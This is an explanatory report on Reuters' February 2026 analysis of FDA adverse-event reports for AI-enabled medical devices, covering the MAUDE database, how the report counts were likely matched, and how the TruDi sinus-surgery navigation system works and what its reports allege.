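# Reuters' February 2026 analysis of FDA adverse-event reports for AI-enabled medical devices

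## The Reuters report and the FDA records it used

In 1995, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates medical devices, authorized the first two devices that used artificial intelligence (AI). Both used pattern-matching software to screen for cervical cancer. By early 2026, the FDA had authorized at least 1,357 AI devices, double the number it had authorized through 2022. Hospitals use these devices to find tumors on scans and detect abnormal heart rhythms, and some patients wear heart monitors at home (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, *FDA Oversight*, 2025).

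On 9 February 2026, Reuters published *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a special report on what can go wrong with AI-enabled medical devices. Syndicated copies in other outlets credit Reuters and have no individual byline, though a credit under a chart of device authorizations names Jaimi Dowdell.

Reuters found that at least 1,401 of the reports the FDA received between 2021 and October 2025 concerned devices on the agency's public list of products that use AI. At least 115 of those reports mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The reports are allegations, and Reuters did not establish that AI caused any of the injuries in them.

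The article draws on FDA safety records, court files and interviews. The FDA records supply the counts and short accounts of many incidents, usually with little detail. The court files are much more detailed, but they cover one product, a navigation system for sinus surgery called TruDi, and give the version of events of two patients who are suing over it. Reuters could not verify the patients' allegations, and a judge's protective order kept reporters from seeing some of the material behind them. Reuters also interviewed doctors, nurses, scientists and regulators, including five unnamed current and former FDA scientists. Those five said the agency was short of staff to review AI devices, which bears on how well the FDA can catch problems but not on what happened to any particular patient.

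### The kind of AI in the devices

The devices in the article use machine learning, in which engineers fit a program's behavior to example data instead of writing it rule by rule. To make a program that finds tumors, for instance, developers give it many scans on which specialists have marked the tumors, and adjust the program's internal numbers until its marks agree closely with the specialists'. Deep learning is a form of machine learning that does this with many-layered networks of simple calculations. The finished program does a narrow job, taking in a scan or a heart trace and returning an outline, a label, a measurement or an alert.

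Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text to generate language in reply to almost any request. Doctors use chatbots to write up notes and patients use them to look up symptoms, which Reuters covered in a separate story. A chatbot may produce fluent text that is false, while a machine-learning device is more likely to miss an abnormal heartbeat or draw a boundary in the wrong place. A doctor using such a device may see only a mark on a screen, with no text to question.

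In November 2026, MedTech Dive reported that patients, providers and companies had sent the FDA hundreds of comments on how it should handle generative AI in medical devices, which was still an open question. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency regulates only some health applications of AI as medical devices, and hospitals also use AI for financial and administrative work.

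### Clearance, predicates and recalls

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which allows a company to sell a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company must show that the new device has the same intended use and that any difference in technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The highest-risk devices generally need premarket approval instead, which requires the company to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. According to Reuters, FDA rules do not require tests on patients for most AI-enabled devices.

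The earlier device in the comparison is called the predicate device. A predicate may have been cleared by comparison with an even older device, so the comparisons can go back through several generations of products. A predicate also doesn't have to use AI. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that makers of AI-enabled devices satisfy the rules by citing earlier products that had no AI-related capabilities. In those cases, the predicate has no algorithm to compare with the new one, so the FDA has to judge the new algorithm on whatever performance data the company submits.

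A recall is a company's correction or removal of a device that breaks FDA rules. It is often a software update or a warning to users rather than a return of the product. The FDA sorts recalls by danger. In a class I recall, there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and class III covers faults unlikely to hurt anyone. The FDA also sorts devices into classes, but in the opposite order, with class III devices carrying the highest risk.

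### Who files adverse-event reports

An adverse-event report is a report to the FDA that a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned. The FDA calls it a "medical device report", or MDR. The agency publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which holds reports from the United States and abroad, according to the FDA's *Data Mining at the Center for Devices and Radiological Health*.

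Federal rules require manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report device problems, but their duties differ. Regulatory Focus explains that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA within 30 days of learning of them, or within five working days for certain high-risk events. Importers also have 30 days. They must report deaths and serious injuries to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and malfunctions to the manufacturer alone. Hospitals and similar institutions, which the rules call user facilities, have ten working days. They must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer alone, or to the FDA if they do not know who the manufacturer is. They do not have to report malfunctions.

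Anyone else, including doctors, nurses, patients and relatives, may report voluntarily, but few do. More than 95% of the reports in MAUDE come from manufacturers, according to Regulatory Focus. Most of what the FDA learns about a mishap in an operating room therefore comes from the device's manufacturer, in the manufacturer's own wording.

Companies do not always meet the deadlines. In March 2025, the medical journal *The BMJ* published a study led by Everhart on late reporting. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on class III devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on class I devices, according to the BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. The dates came from the manufacturers, who may have misreported some.

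Each report falls under one of three main event types: death, serious injury or malfunction. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. Malfunctions make up most of the database. For the period from September 2019 to the end of 2022, Everhart and colleagues counted 13,587 manufacturer reports of deaths, 1,552,268 of injuries and 2,866,693 of malfunctions, figures that HealthDay News (2025) also gives. That is about 1.3 million reports a year, well above the "several hundred thousand" that the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* still gives. The 1,401 reports that Reuters found over nearly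 five years are a tiny share of the reports the FDA receives, but this by itself doesn't show whether AI devices are safer than others, because the figures don't include how many of each were in use.

### What a MAUDE record contains

The record below is invented, but its fields follow the FDA's guide to the database, *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. Suppose a hospital uses a machine-learning program to mark suspected tumors on mammograms. After a software update, a radiologist notices that the program is placing marks to one side of the tumor, reads the image without the program, and tells the manufacturer. No patient comes to harm.

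| Field | Entry in the invented record | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Report Number | 1234567-2025-00012 | The filer's identification number, the year, and the filer's running count for that year. Voluntary reports have a number beginning with "MW". |
| Reporter Type | Manufacturer | The party that sent the report to the FDA. |
| Initial Reporter Occupation | Physician | The person who first raised the problem, here the radiologist. |
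| Type of Reportable Event | Malfunction | The alternatives include death and serious injury. |
| Date of Event | 3 March 2025 | The actual date or a best estimate. |
| Initial Date Received by Manufacturer | 5 March 2025 | The day the company learned of the event. |
| Initial Report FDA Received Date | 2 April 2025 | 28 days later, so the company met its 30-day limit. |
| Brand Name; PMA/510K Number | The trade name and the clearance number | Together they identify the product and the FDA decision that let it onto the market. |
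| Medical Device Problem Code | Computer Software Problem | The filer picks from a fixed list. |
| Health Effect – Clinical Code | No clinical signs, symptoms or conditions | Another fixed list, for what happened to the patient. |
| Event or Problem Description | The radiologist's complaint, as the company retells it | Free text, after the FDA has removed protected information. |
| Was Device Evaluated by Manufacturer? | Yes | In many real cases the company never examines the device. |
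| Additional Manufacturer Narrative | Engineers reproduced the shift and traced it to the update | The company's own investigation and conclusion. |
| Type of Report | Initial, Follow-up | The company has added to the report once since filing it. |

The same record can contain both a complaint and the manufacturer's answer to it, so a reader who quotes only one leaves out the other side's account. Records can also change after a company sends a follow-up. The FDA displays the newest information and adds any new narrative to the old, so a report that lists a software fault as the cause in March may include a different explanation by June.

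No field in the adverse-event reports records whether a device uses AI, so Reuters took that information from the FDA AI list. The problem codes are little help in finding AI incidents. In one tally of codes from the FDA's open data service, dated 8 September 2026, "Computer Software Problem" appears 11,850 times and "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings" 156,996 times. Either code could reasonably apply to an algorithm that misreads a scan, but also to many faults that involve no AI. A further 72,988 entries carry a code meaning that the filer identified no problem with the device or its use.

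### What the FDA warns about the reports

Much of the FDA's guide to MAUDE consists of warnings, the most important being that a report does not by itself show that the device caused or contributed to the event. The agency says cause is especially hard to establish when nobody has verified the circumstances or examined the device. Under federal rules, filing a report is not an admission of fault, and a company that reports an injury may deny in the same document that its product had anything to do with it. A report that contains the word "death" counts as a death report only if the person reporting believes that the device was, or may have been, a factor.

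The FDA also warns against using the reports to determine how often a device fails, whether failures are becoming more common, or which of two devices is safer. MAUDE is a passive system, meaning the agency waits for reports to arrive. Many events are never reported, some reports are inaccurate, and the database does not show how often people use a device. If a product's use grows from 100 hospitals to 1,000, its reports may multiply with no change in its safety.

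The records often lack detail. If a filer leaves a field blank, that field does not appear in the record. The FDA also removes some information from the narratives, marking where it has taken out trade secrets or confidential business information with "(b)(4)" and personal or medical information with "(b)(6)". The (b)(4) redactions could easily matter for AI devices, since details of how an algorithm works are the kind of information a company would call a trade secret.

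The number of reports can differ from the number of incidents. Reuters notes that the FDA sometimes receives several reports about a single event. Under the filing rules, the hospital, the importer and the manufacturer may each have to report a patient's death. One report can also cover many events. For years the FDA let some companies submit quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, and it kept the spreadsheets out of public view. According to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*, companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions through that program in 2017 alone.

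The FDA ended the program in 2019, before the period Reuters examined, but it still allows some summary reports under exemptions. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a *BMJ* study of these summaries. In 11% of them, the company had wrongly entered the number of events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events. In 38%, it had chosen "insufficient information" as the device problem. Duplicates make the count of reports higher than the number of incidents, while summaries and unreported events make it lower. The published figures don't show which effect is larger among the 1,401 reports.

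### Changes to MAUDE in 2026

On 11 March 2026, a month after the Reuters article, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace its separate databases for drugs, vaccines, devices and other products. AEMS did not include device reports at first. In its announcement, the FDA listed MAUDE among the systems AEMS would replace in May.

Sources conflict on whether MAUDE was replaced by its May deadline. In *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, a guide for device companies dated 4 June, Chen (2026) treats MAUDE as already replaced. But *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published on 15 July by the subscription news service The Capitol Forum, describes MAUDE as a database updated monthly. The July analysis is the better evidence because its publisher was using the data rather than repeating a timetable. It suggests that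 MAUDE remained in use after the deadline, at least for a while, though the two systems may have run side by side.

The change does not affect the records Reuters counted, which end in October 2025, or the duty to report, but it could affect anyone who tries to repeat the count. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note to companies, notes that AEMS offers adverse events back to 1986, while MAUDE covers only the last ten years, and that AEMS users can sort and chart the results. The FDA also announced in May that it would stop supporting certain event codes in electronic device reports. Morgan Lewis expects easier searching to bring more scrutiny from consumers and plaintiffs' lawyers, and more misreadings. Although the firm advises the companies that would face that scrutiny, the risk of misreading is real, because a chart of raw report counts looks much like a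 chart of failure rates.

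## How the 1,401 reports were counted

Reuters had to match adverse-event reports to devices on the FDA's AI list to count 1,401 reports, then pick out the 115 that mentioned software, algorithms or programming. It does not explain how it matched reports to devices and does not appear to have published a separate note on its methods, so anyone checking the count has to infer part of the procedure from the FDA's records.

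### The FDA AI list

The list is a table on the FDA's website with one row for each authorization. Each row gives the date of the FDA's decision, the submission number, the device, the company, the medical specialty of the lead review panel, and a three-letter product code for the type of device. When Reuters published its article, the list had 1,357 entries, with decisions dated from 29 September 1995 to 29 September 2025. About half of the entries date from 2023 or later.

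According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency identifies these devices mainly by searching the public summaries of its decisions for AI-related terms from its own glossary, or by looking at how it has classified the device. It does not inspect every device on the market for AI. Some classifications imply AI, such as "Cardiovascular Machine Learning-Based Notification Software", which the FDA published in September 2026. Most do not, so the FDA relies heavily on the wording of the summary to identify those devices. In a 510(k) application the company writes the summary, so a device can be left off the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices because its maker didn't use the terms the agency searches for. The FDA encourages companies to include information about AI in their summaries to make these devices easier to identify.

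In a 2022 version of its page *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA described searching manufacturers' published materials as well as its own public information. The current description doesn't include manufacturers' materials, so the agency can now more easily miss a company that advertises AI to surgeons but leaves it out of the summary.

The list also lags behind the FDA's decisions, because the agency adds a device only when it updates the list after publishing the device's summary. The FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* noted in July 2025 that the latest update had come after a nine-month gap, and advised readers who could not find a device on the list to check other sources. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) uses the same total as Reuters and dates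 it to 5 December 2025, more than two months after the newest decision on the list.

The entries Reuters calls "products" are authorizations, and one product can have many. BriefCase, a family of image-analysis programs from the company Aidoc, has about 30 rows. A single row can also cover several products. A July 2025 row for Samsung Medison lists ten ultrasound systems. The number of distinct products is probably well below 1,357, but counting them from the list requires deciding which versions to treat as the same product.

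The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices has grown since Reuters used it. MedTech Dive reported more than 1,400 devices after the March 2026 update, including 331 that the FDA authorized in 2025, the most in any year. The FDA updated the list again on 16 June and 4 September, according to *CDRH New*, a log of changes to the agency's device pages. The software vendor IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries after the September update, the newest from 29 June 2026. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) also puts the total at over 1,600.

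That is 257 (19%) more entries than Reuters had. Some of them are older devices that the FDA added later, so repeating the count with the current list could give a higher total for the same years, even if no further reports had come in.

### Matching reports to devices

MAUDE has no field for AI, so Reuters had to match reports to the list another way. It could have used the submission number, the product code or the brand name, each of which produces different errors.

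The submission number is the most precise, because it identifies one FDA decision on one product or product family. But companies often need several clearances for a product as they change it, and a report may carry a number from before the company added AI. A search by number would miss that report, along with any report in which the filer left the field blank. It would also count a report on any of Samsung's ten ultrasound systems, whether or not the AI had anything to do with the problem. For devices with premarket approval, the FDA numbers later changes as supplements. The list includes supplement 8 to approval P140011, for a Siemens mammography machine, but a report that gives only P140011 may concern an earlier version.

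Product codes are much broader, because each one covers every device of one type, whichever company makes it and whether or not it uses AI. On the list, for instance, LNH is the code for MRI scanners from GE, Siemens, Philips and other companies, and NBW is the code for two blood glucose monitors. Matching by code would find nearly all the reports on listed devices, but it would also add reports on MRI scanners and glucose monitors that don't use AI. The problem is smaller for codes such as QNP, which covers software for finding lesions during procedures like colonoscopy, since many products of that type use AI.

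Brand names are easy to search for, but people spell them differently and unrelated products can share one. The list has two products called Aurora, a GE scanner and a sleep-medicine product from EnsoData. A brand name also tends to stay the same when a company adds AI. Medtronic's LINQ II heart monitor first appears on the list with a decision from June 2021, so a search by name for all of 2021 could include reports on monitors from before that clearance. Searching for the AI's name would not solve this, because Medtronic called it Zelda in the 2021 clearance and AccuRhythm in one from April 2023, and a doctor reporting a faulty monitor may use neither name.

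Reuters is more likely to have matched reports by submission number, brand name or both than by product code alone. MAUDE receives about 1.3 million manufacturer reports a year, and the product codes on the FDA AI list include those for glucose monitors, defibrillators, and MRI and CT scanners. Using those codes alone would very probably have produced far more than 1,401 reports in nearly five years. Reuters may also have checked the results by hand, since there were few enough to do so.

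### Whether the count includes TruDi

TruDi, the sinus-surgery navigation system, is the main example in the Reuters article, but it is not on the FDA AI list, from which the count starts. The FDA cleared version 2 of TruDi on 30 January 2020 under the number K192397, according to the clearance file republished by Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy. It cleared version 3 on 21 July 2023 under the number K231862. When Reuters published, the list did not include either number, the name TruDi, or Acclarent, the company that sold the system. Biosense Webster, which applied for both clearances, is on the list, but for a heart-mapping system called CARTO 3.

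The likely explanation is the wording of the summaries. Acclarent announced TruDi's machine-learning software in 2021, after version 2 was cleared, so there was no reason for the version 2 summary to describe it. The version 3 summary, also republished by Innolitics, lists "segmentation manual editing" and a 3D view of the path to the target among the changes. Segmentation means marking which parts of an image belong to which anatomical structure, and software often uses machine learning to do it. But the summary doesn't use terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", so a search for AI terms would miss it. TruDi's product code, PGW, wouldn't identify it as an AI device either, because the code covers image-guided surgery systems with or without AI. The FDA's older method might have found TruDi, since Acclarent advertised the AI on social media.

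The TruDi reports are probably not among the 1,401. Neither the TruDi clearances nor the Acclarent name is on the list, so Reuters could not have found the reports by matching submission numbers or brand names. The list does include Brainlab's ENT EM, another navigation system for ear, nose and throat surgery, which has the same product code as TruDi, PGW. A search for that code would bring in reports on TruDi and on a rival system from Fiagon, but Reuters is unlikely to have matched reports this way. It could have added the TruDi reports by hand, but it describes the 1,401 as reports on devices that are on the list.

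The dates also suggest two separate searches, because Reuters' tally of TruDi injuries runs to November 2025 while the overall count stops in October. It would therefore be a mistake to describe the 100 or more TruDi reports as 7% of the 1,401, or to subtract them to count the reports about other devices. Adding them would not give a reliable total either, because the tallies end in different months and TruDi may not be the only AI device missing from the list.

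### The software filter

Reuters does not explain how it found the 115 reports that mentioned software, algorithms or programming. It could have used the problem codes, searched the text of the reports, or done both.

If reports were counted by problem code, a report that a program missed a tumor might count only if the filer chose the software code over the one for incorrect results. A text search would depend on the report's wording. The report on Sonio Detect, a program that analyzes fetal ultrasound images, contains the phrase "software ai algorithm is faulty", so almost any search would find it. But a nurse who writes that a heart monitor failed to record a long pause in a patient's heartbeat may be describing an algorithm's error without using any of the search terms. A text search would also find reports in which the company concludes that its software worked correctly, so someone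 would have to read the results and remove these.

Even a perfect search for software problems would also find problems unrelated to AI, because devices that use AI also contain ordinary software that stores files, displays images and exchanges data with the hospital's network. Medtronic told Reuters that some of the incidents with its heart monitors came from problems with displaying data, not from the AI. The 115 reports may well include such faults. The other 1,286 reports do not contain the word "software", but any of them could still involve an AI error.

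### The arithmetic

The 115 reports that mention a software-related problem are 8.2% of the 1,401. This percentage does not measure the share of failures that AI caused. Over the 58 months from January 2021 to October 2025, there was an average of about 24 reports a month, about two of which mentioned such a problem.

There were on average 1.03 reports per entry (1,401 reports for 1,357 entries), but the reports may have been concentrated on a small share of devices. Reuters refers to reports on "dozens" of AI-enhanced devices besides TruDi. If the 1,401 reports concerned 60 devices, for example, they would average about 23 per device, and the great majority of entries would have none. A few widely used devices could also account for most of the total. Reuters did not publish a breakdown by product, so readers cannot tell whether the reports reflect many small problems or a few large ones.

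The average has other weaknesses. Counting products instead of authorizations would raise it, because families such as BriefCase would count once or a few times instead of about 30. The devices also had very different amounts of time to accumulate reports. About half of the entries date from 2023 or later, and a device cleared in September 2025 had only about a month before the count ended. Most importantly, the average doesn't account for how many devices were in use, so it is not a reporting rate.

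### Errors in both directions

The count can include reports of problems that did not involve AI and leave out reports of problems that did. For example, if the moving table of an MRI scanner trapped a patient's hand, and the scanner was on the list because it uses AI to sharpen images, the report would be among the 1,401 even though the AI had no part in the accident. If the scanner's control program froze during an examination, the report would be in both the 1,401 and the 115, again with no AI involved.

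A radiologist might report that a listed mammography program failed to mark an obvious tumor. The AI is the likely cause, but the report may not be among the 115 if the radiologist never mentions software. If an AI navigation system gives a surgeon misleading information but its maker left AI out of the public summary, a report of the incident will probably be missing from both the 115 and the 1,401.

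The count can easily include faults unrelated to AI because many entries on the list are for whole machines or large systems. Besides MRI and CT scanners, the list includes a defibrillator, a spinal fusion system and a genetic test from 23andMe. A broken part in any of these could lead to a report. The list has no column for the function that uses AI, and a MAUDE record may not make clear whether that function was running at the time.

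Missed events are harder to estimate. Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries on the current list, according to IntuitionLabs. When a radiology program misses something on a scan, the patient may not learn of it for months, and the doctor who finds the disease may not know that a program analyzed the earlier scan. Such errors seem less likely to be reported to the FDA than a visible accident in an operating room.

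Reuters writes "at least 1,401" to allow for omissions. If the matching was accurate, the figure is a minimum for reports on listed devices. However, both this count and the 115 can include events that had nothing to do with AI and miss others in which AI was at fault, so neither is a minimum or a maximum for the number of times AI failed.

### What the reports allege

Reuters describes examples but does not sort all 1,401 reports by type of allegation. It also does not give the numbers of deaths, injuries and malfunctions among them. Most reports in MAUDE as a whole are of malfunctions, but that may not be true for AI devices. The table lists the allegations for which Reuters gives a number or describes a case.

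| Allegation | Device | On the FDA AI list when Reuters published? | Number | Harm alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions and adverse events since the addition of AI | TruDi | No | At least 100 reports | At least 10 people injured, most of them allegedly after the system gave surgeons the wrong location for an instrument |
| Leak of cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, from the nose | TruDi | No | 1 patient | The leak itself |
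| Puncture of the base of the skull | TruDi | No | 1 patient | The puncture itself |
| Accidental injury to a major artery | TruDi | No | 2 patients | A stroke in each patient |
| Failure to recognize abnormal heart rhythms or pauses | Medtronic LINQ heart monitors | Yes | At least 16 reports | None |
| Wrong labels on fetal body parts | Sonio Detect | Yes | 1 report | None |

The rows overlap, since the four TruDi patients appear to be among the 10 or more people injured. The article dates the Sonio Detect report to June 2025 in the main text but to June 2022 under a quotation. June 2025 is almost certainly correct, because the program's first entry on the FDA AI list is from July 2023.

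All the injuries Reuters describes involve TruDi, whose reports are probably not among the 1,401. The only reports it describes on listed devices are at least 16 on Medtronic's monitors and one on Sonio Detect, about 1.2% of the total. None of them mentions harm to a patient. Even if all 17 are among the 115 reports that mention software, algorithms or programming, Reuters gives no details about the other 98. Some of the remaining reports may describe serious injuries or deaths, but the article doesn't say how many or which devices they concern.

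## How the TruDi system locates instruments and what its reports allege

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat (ENT) surgeons where the tip of an instrument is on a scan of the patient's head. It has tracked instruments with magnetic sensors since its launch in 2018. In 2021 Acclarent added machine learning, which labels the anatomy on the scan and helps plan routes through it. Most of the injuries in the FDA reports allegedly involved TruDi showing an instrument in the wrong place. TruDi calculates an instrument's location from the magnetic sensors, apparently without AI.

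### Balloon sinuplasty and the nearby anatomy

The sinuses are air-filled cavities in the bones of the face and skull that drain into the nose through narrow openings. In chronic sinusitis, they stay inflamed for months. Doctors try medication first, but at least 20% of patients do not respond well enough and may need surgery, according to Acclarent (2021).

One option is balloon sinuplasty. The surgeon passes a thin guidewire through the nostril into the sinus, slides a balloon along the wire, inflates it to widen the opening, and then removes the balloon and wire. Acclarent sells both balloons for this operation and the navigation system.

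The surgeon watches through an endoscope, a narrow camera in the nose that shows the surface in front of it but nothing behind the bone. The surgeon may lose sight of the guidewire's tip once it enters a sinus, so Acclarent sells a guidewire with a magnetic sensor in its tip, which lets the surgeon confirm the tip's position on the scan. The FDA cleared this guidewire in May 2019, according to Innolitics.

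A few millimeters matter because the sinuses lie close to the brain, the eyes and major blood vessels. The internal carotid arteries, which supply the brain, run along the side walls of the sphenoid sinus, the one farthest back in the head, and the optic nerves pass close by. In places, the bone between the sinus and these arteries and nerves is less than a millimeter thick. A thin floor of bone called the skull base separates the brain from the nose and upper sinuses below.

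If an instrument breaks through the skull base, the fluid around the brain can leak out through the nose, and bacteria can get in. Damage to an optic nerve can cause blindness. A torn carotid artery can bleed heavily, and a clot that forms at the injury can travel to the brain and cause a stroke. Carotid injuries are very rare, occurring in fewer than 1% of routine endoscopic sinus operations.

In June 2017, before TruDi existed, the FDA warned surgeons that errors in navigation systems had led to deaths and serious injuries. According to the FDA's *Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017), many factors contributed to the errors, and no system carried a greater risk than the others.

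### How TruDi tracks an instrument

Before the operation, staff load the patient's computed tomography (CT) scan onto TruDi's workstation. The patient's head then rests in the middle of an emitter pad, which produces a weak magnetic field of known shape. Acclarent's *TruDi Navigation System Instructions for Use* (2022) gives the main working area as 20 by 20 by 16 cm, enough to surround the part of the head where the surgeon is working.

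Each navigated instrument has a small magnetic sensor in its tip. A changing magnetic field induces a current in the sensor that depends on where the sensor is and which way it points. The system uses this current to calculate the tip's position ten times a second.

Patients can move their heads during the operation, so the surgeon sticks a patch with another sensor to the patient's forehead. If the head moves 5 mm to the left, the forehead sensor and the instrument both move 5 mm to the left, and the system can calculate that the instrument has not moved within the head. This works only if the patch stays in place.

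The system has now located the instrument relative to the forehead, but it must still match that position to a point on the scan, a step called registration. The surgeon traces the patient's face with a tracked probe, and the software matches the traced shape to the face on the scan. ENTtoday's *Here Are Some New Advances in Sinus Navigation Systems* (2022) describes software that does this by building a 3D model from the CT scan and lining up its contours with the traced ones.

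Registration finds a rotation R and a shift t that convert a position x, measured relative to the forehead sensor, to the same position on the scan, Rx + t. Registration software usually chooses the R and t that bring the traced points as close as possible overall to the scanned face.

TruDi then applies the same alignment to every position it measures, so a poor registration puts every instrument in the wrong place on the screen. The error can also grow with depth, because the surgeon traces the outside of the face but operates well behind it. If the alignment is exact at the tip of the nose but rotated by one degree, a point 7 cm farther back will be off by about 1.2 mm.

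Finally, the system draws an icon on the scan to mark the instrument's tip. The surgeon can watch the icon alongside the endoscope picture. TruDi can display only one navigated instrument at a time.

The instructions tell surgeons to keep verifying the instrument's position by their usual clinical methods. One common method is to touch a landmark visible through the endoscope and check that the icon is on the same landmark on the scan. The instructions also warn surgeons never to push an instrument against unknown resistance. If the position still seems wrong after they remove any metal from the area, they should stop using the navigation system and continue with the endoscope alone.

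### How accurate TruDi is in tests

TruDi's accuracy specification is 2 mm RMS, which stands for root mean square. To calculate it, testers measure the distance between the real and displayed positions many times, square each error, take the average of the squares, and then take the square root:

RMS = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

Squaring gives large errors more weight, but individual errors can still exceed an RMS of 2 mm. If four readings are off by 1 mm and a fifth by 4 mm, the squared errors add up to 20 and average 4, so the RMS is 2 mm even though one error is twice that. The instructions for surgeons instead give the accuracy as "within 2 mm", which a reader could easily take for a limit on every reading.

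The company reported two kinds of accuracy test to the FDA. It compared TruDi's readings with those of a highly accurate robot in the bench test, and went through the whole procedure, including registration, in the simulated-use test. The table gives each test's average error, with the standard deviation (a measure of how much the errors varied) in brackets. The figures come from Innolitics' republished copies of the clearance files for TruDi's second and third versions, V2 and V3. The V2 file also includes results for the two older products the company compared with TruDi.

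| System | Bench error | Error in simulated use |
|---|---|---|
| First version of TruDi | 0.55 mm (0.7) | 0.63 mm (0.2) |
| TruDi V2 | 0.55 mm (0.7) | 1.1 mm (0.2) |
| TruDi V3 | 0.55 mm (0.2) | 1.2 mm (0.2) |
| Fiagon, a rival system | 0.9 mm (0.34) | 1.79 mm (0.4) |

All the results are well within the 2 mm specification. V3's average error more than doubled from bench testing to simulated use, probably because registration adds error. In simulated use, V2 did worse than the first version but better than the Fiagon system. The FDA accepted that the differences raised no new safety concerns. The tests may not have been identical across products, so small differences between their results mean little.

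These figures are for a system that is working properly. In the simulated-use test of V3, a 2 mm error would have been very unusual, at four standard deviations above the average. Such a test may not include problems that can occur in surgery, such as the forehead patch slipping or the surgeon tracing the face carelessly. For V2, the company also rehearsed complete sinuplasties on cadavers, but used them only to estimate accuracy qualitatively. Neither application included results from patients, and the FDA did not require any.

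### What machine learning added

On 30 September 2021, Acclarent launched TruSeg and TruPath, two features for TruDi, in a software package that uses a machine-learning algorithm. TruSeg segments the CT scan, marking structures such as the eyes and the brain. Such programs typically divide a scan into millions of tiny cubes and label each one.

TruSeg can turn a labeled structure into a "beacon", which alerts the surgeon during the operation when a navigated instrument comes close to it. Surgeons can also place beacons themselves, so not every proximity alert depends on AI.

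TruPath draws a route on the scan between two points that the surgeon chooses. Acclarent describes it as the shortest valid path that does not cross bone. It is unclear how much of this is machine learning. Conventional algorithms have found shortest routes around obstacles for decades, and bone is easy to recognize on a CT scan because it appears bright. TruPath may therefore use conventional algorithms, perhaps with help from the AI's labels. The shortest route may not be safe, so the surgeon still has to judge whether to follow it.

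Both features are planning tools, listed under "Planning Mode" in the March 2022 instructions, while registration and navigation have their own chapters. The surgeon chooses whether to apply segmentation, so a hospital having the new software does not mean the AI was in use during a particular operation.

The launch announcement contained no figures for how often TruSeg labels anatomy correctly. It credited TruDi with "consistent accuracy", but the footnote cited a set of instructions from November 2018, almost three years before the AI features came out. It also included praise from a surgeon who was a paid consultant to Acclarent. The company warned in its safety information that inaccurate navigation could injure the eye sockets or the central nervous system.

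### Whether the FDA cleared the AI features

The FDA cleared the first version on 10 March 2018 as the Acclarent ENT Navigation System, according to Innolitics' *Acclarent ENT Navigation System (K173628)*. TruDi is the product's trade name. Surgeons first used it on patients on 16 April at two US facilities, Johnson & Johnson (2018) announced at the launch.

That clearance covered sinus procedures. In January 2020, 20 months before Acclarent launched the AI features, the FDA cleared V2, extending TruDi to skull base surgery and allowing magnetic resonance (MR) scans as well as CT.

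The FDA cleared V3 in July 2023. According to the 510k Database's *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*, the agency took 28 days to review it as a "special" 510(k), a faster process for companies that modify their own devices. The segmentation editing and 3D path view added in V3 look like improvements to existing TruDi tools, since surgeons would only need to edit a segmentation if the software could already produce one.

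The AI features therefore probably did not have their own clearance when Acclarent launched them. An FDA record of a 2023 recall supports this because it lists software version 2.3.1 under the January 2020 clearance, and the instructions for version 2.3 already include TruSeg and TruPath. A separate clearance under another name is possible, but the V3 application compares the product only with V2.

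A company may legally change a cleared device without a new application if the change could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the company makes the initial judgment itself. If Acclarent added the AI features this way, they were on the market for nearly 22 months before the FDA cleared another version of TruDi. Both operations in the Texas stroke lawsuits took place in that period.

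It is also unclear how closely the FDA examined the AI when it reviewed V3. The company reported testing all of the system's functions, but the public summary gives no figures for segmentation. The FDA may have seen more detailed results.

### Which faults could involve AI

A navigation system can mislead a surgeon by showing the instrument in the wrong place, or by showing it in the right place on a scan with wrong labels or a bad route. The table lists the main possibilities, based on the company's description of the system.

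| Fault | What the surgeon would see | Does it involve AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor registration | Every instrument appears in the wrong place | Apparently not |
| Forehead patch slips after registration | Every instrument appears in the wrong place from then on | No |
| Metal or electrical noise distorts the magnetic field | The icon drifts, changes color or disappears | No |
| Wrong calibration of an instrument | That instrument's tip appears in the wrong place, while others may be correct | No |
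| Wrong segmentation | The icon is correct, but a label is in the wrong place and an alert may come late or not at all | Yes |
| Bad route | The icon is correct, but the suggested path is unsuitable | Possibly |

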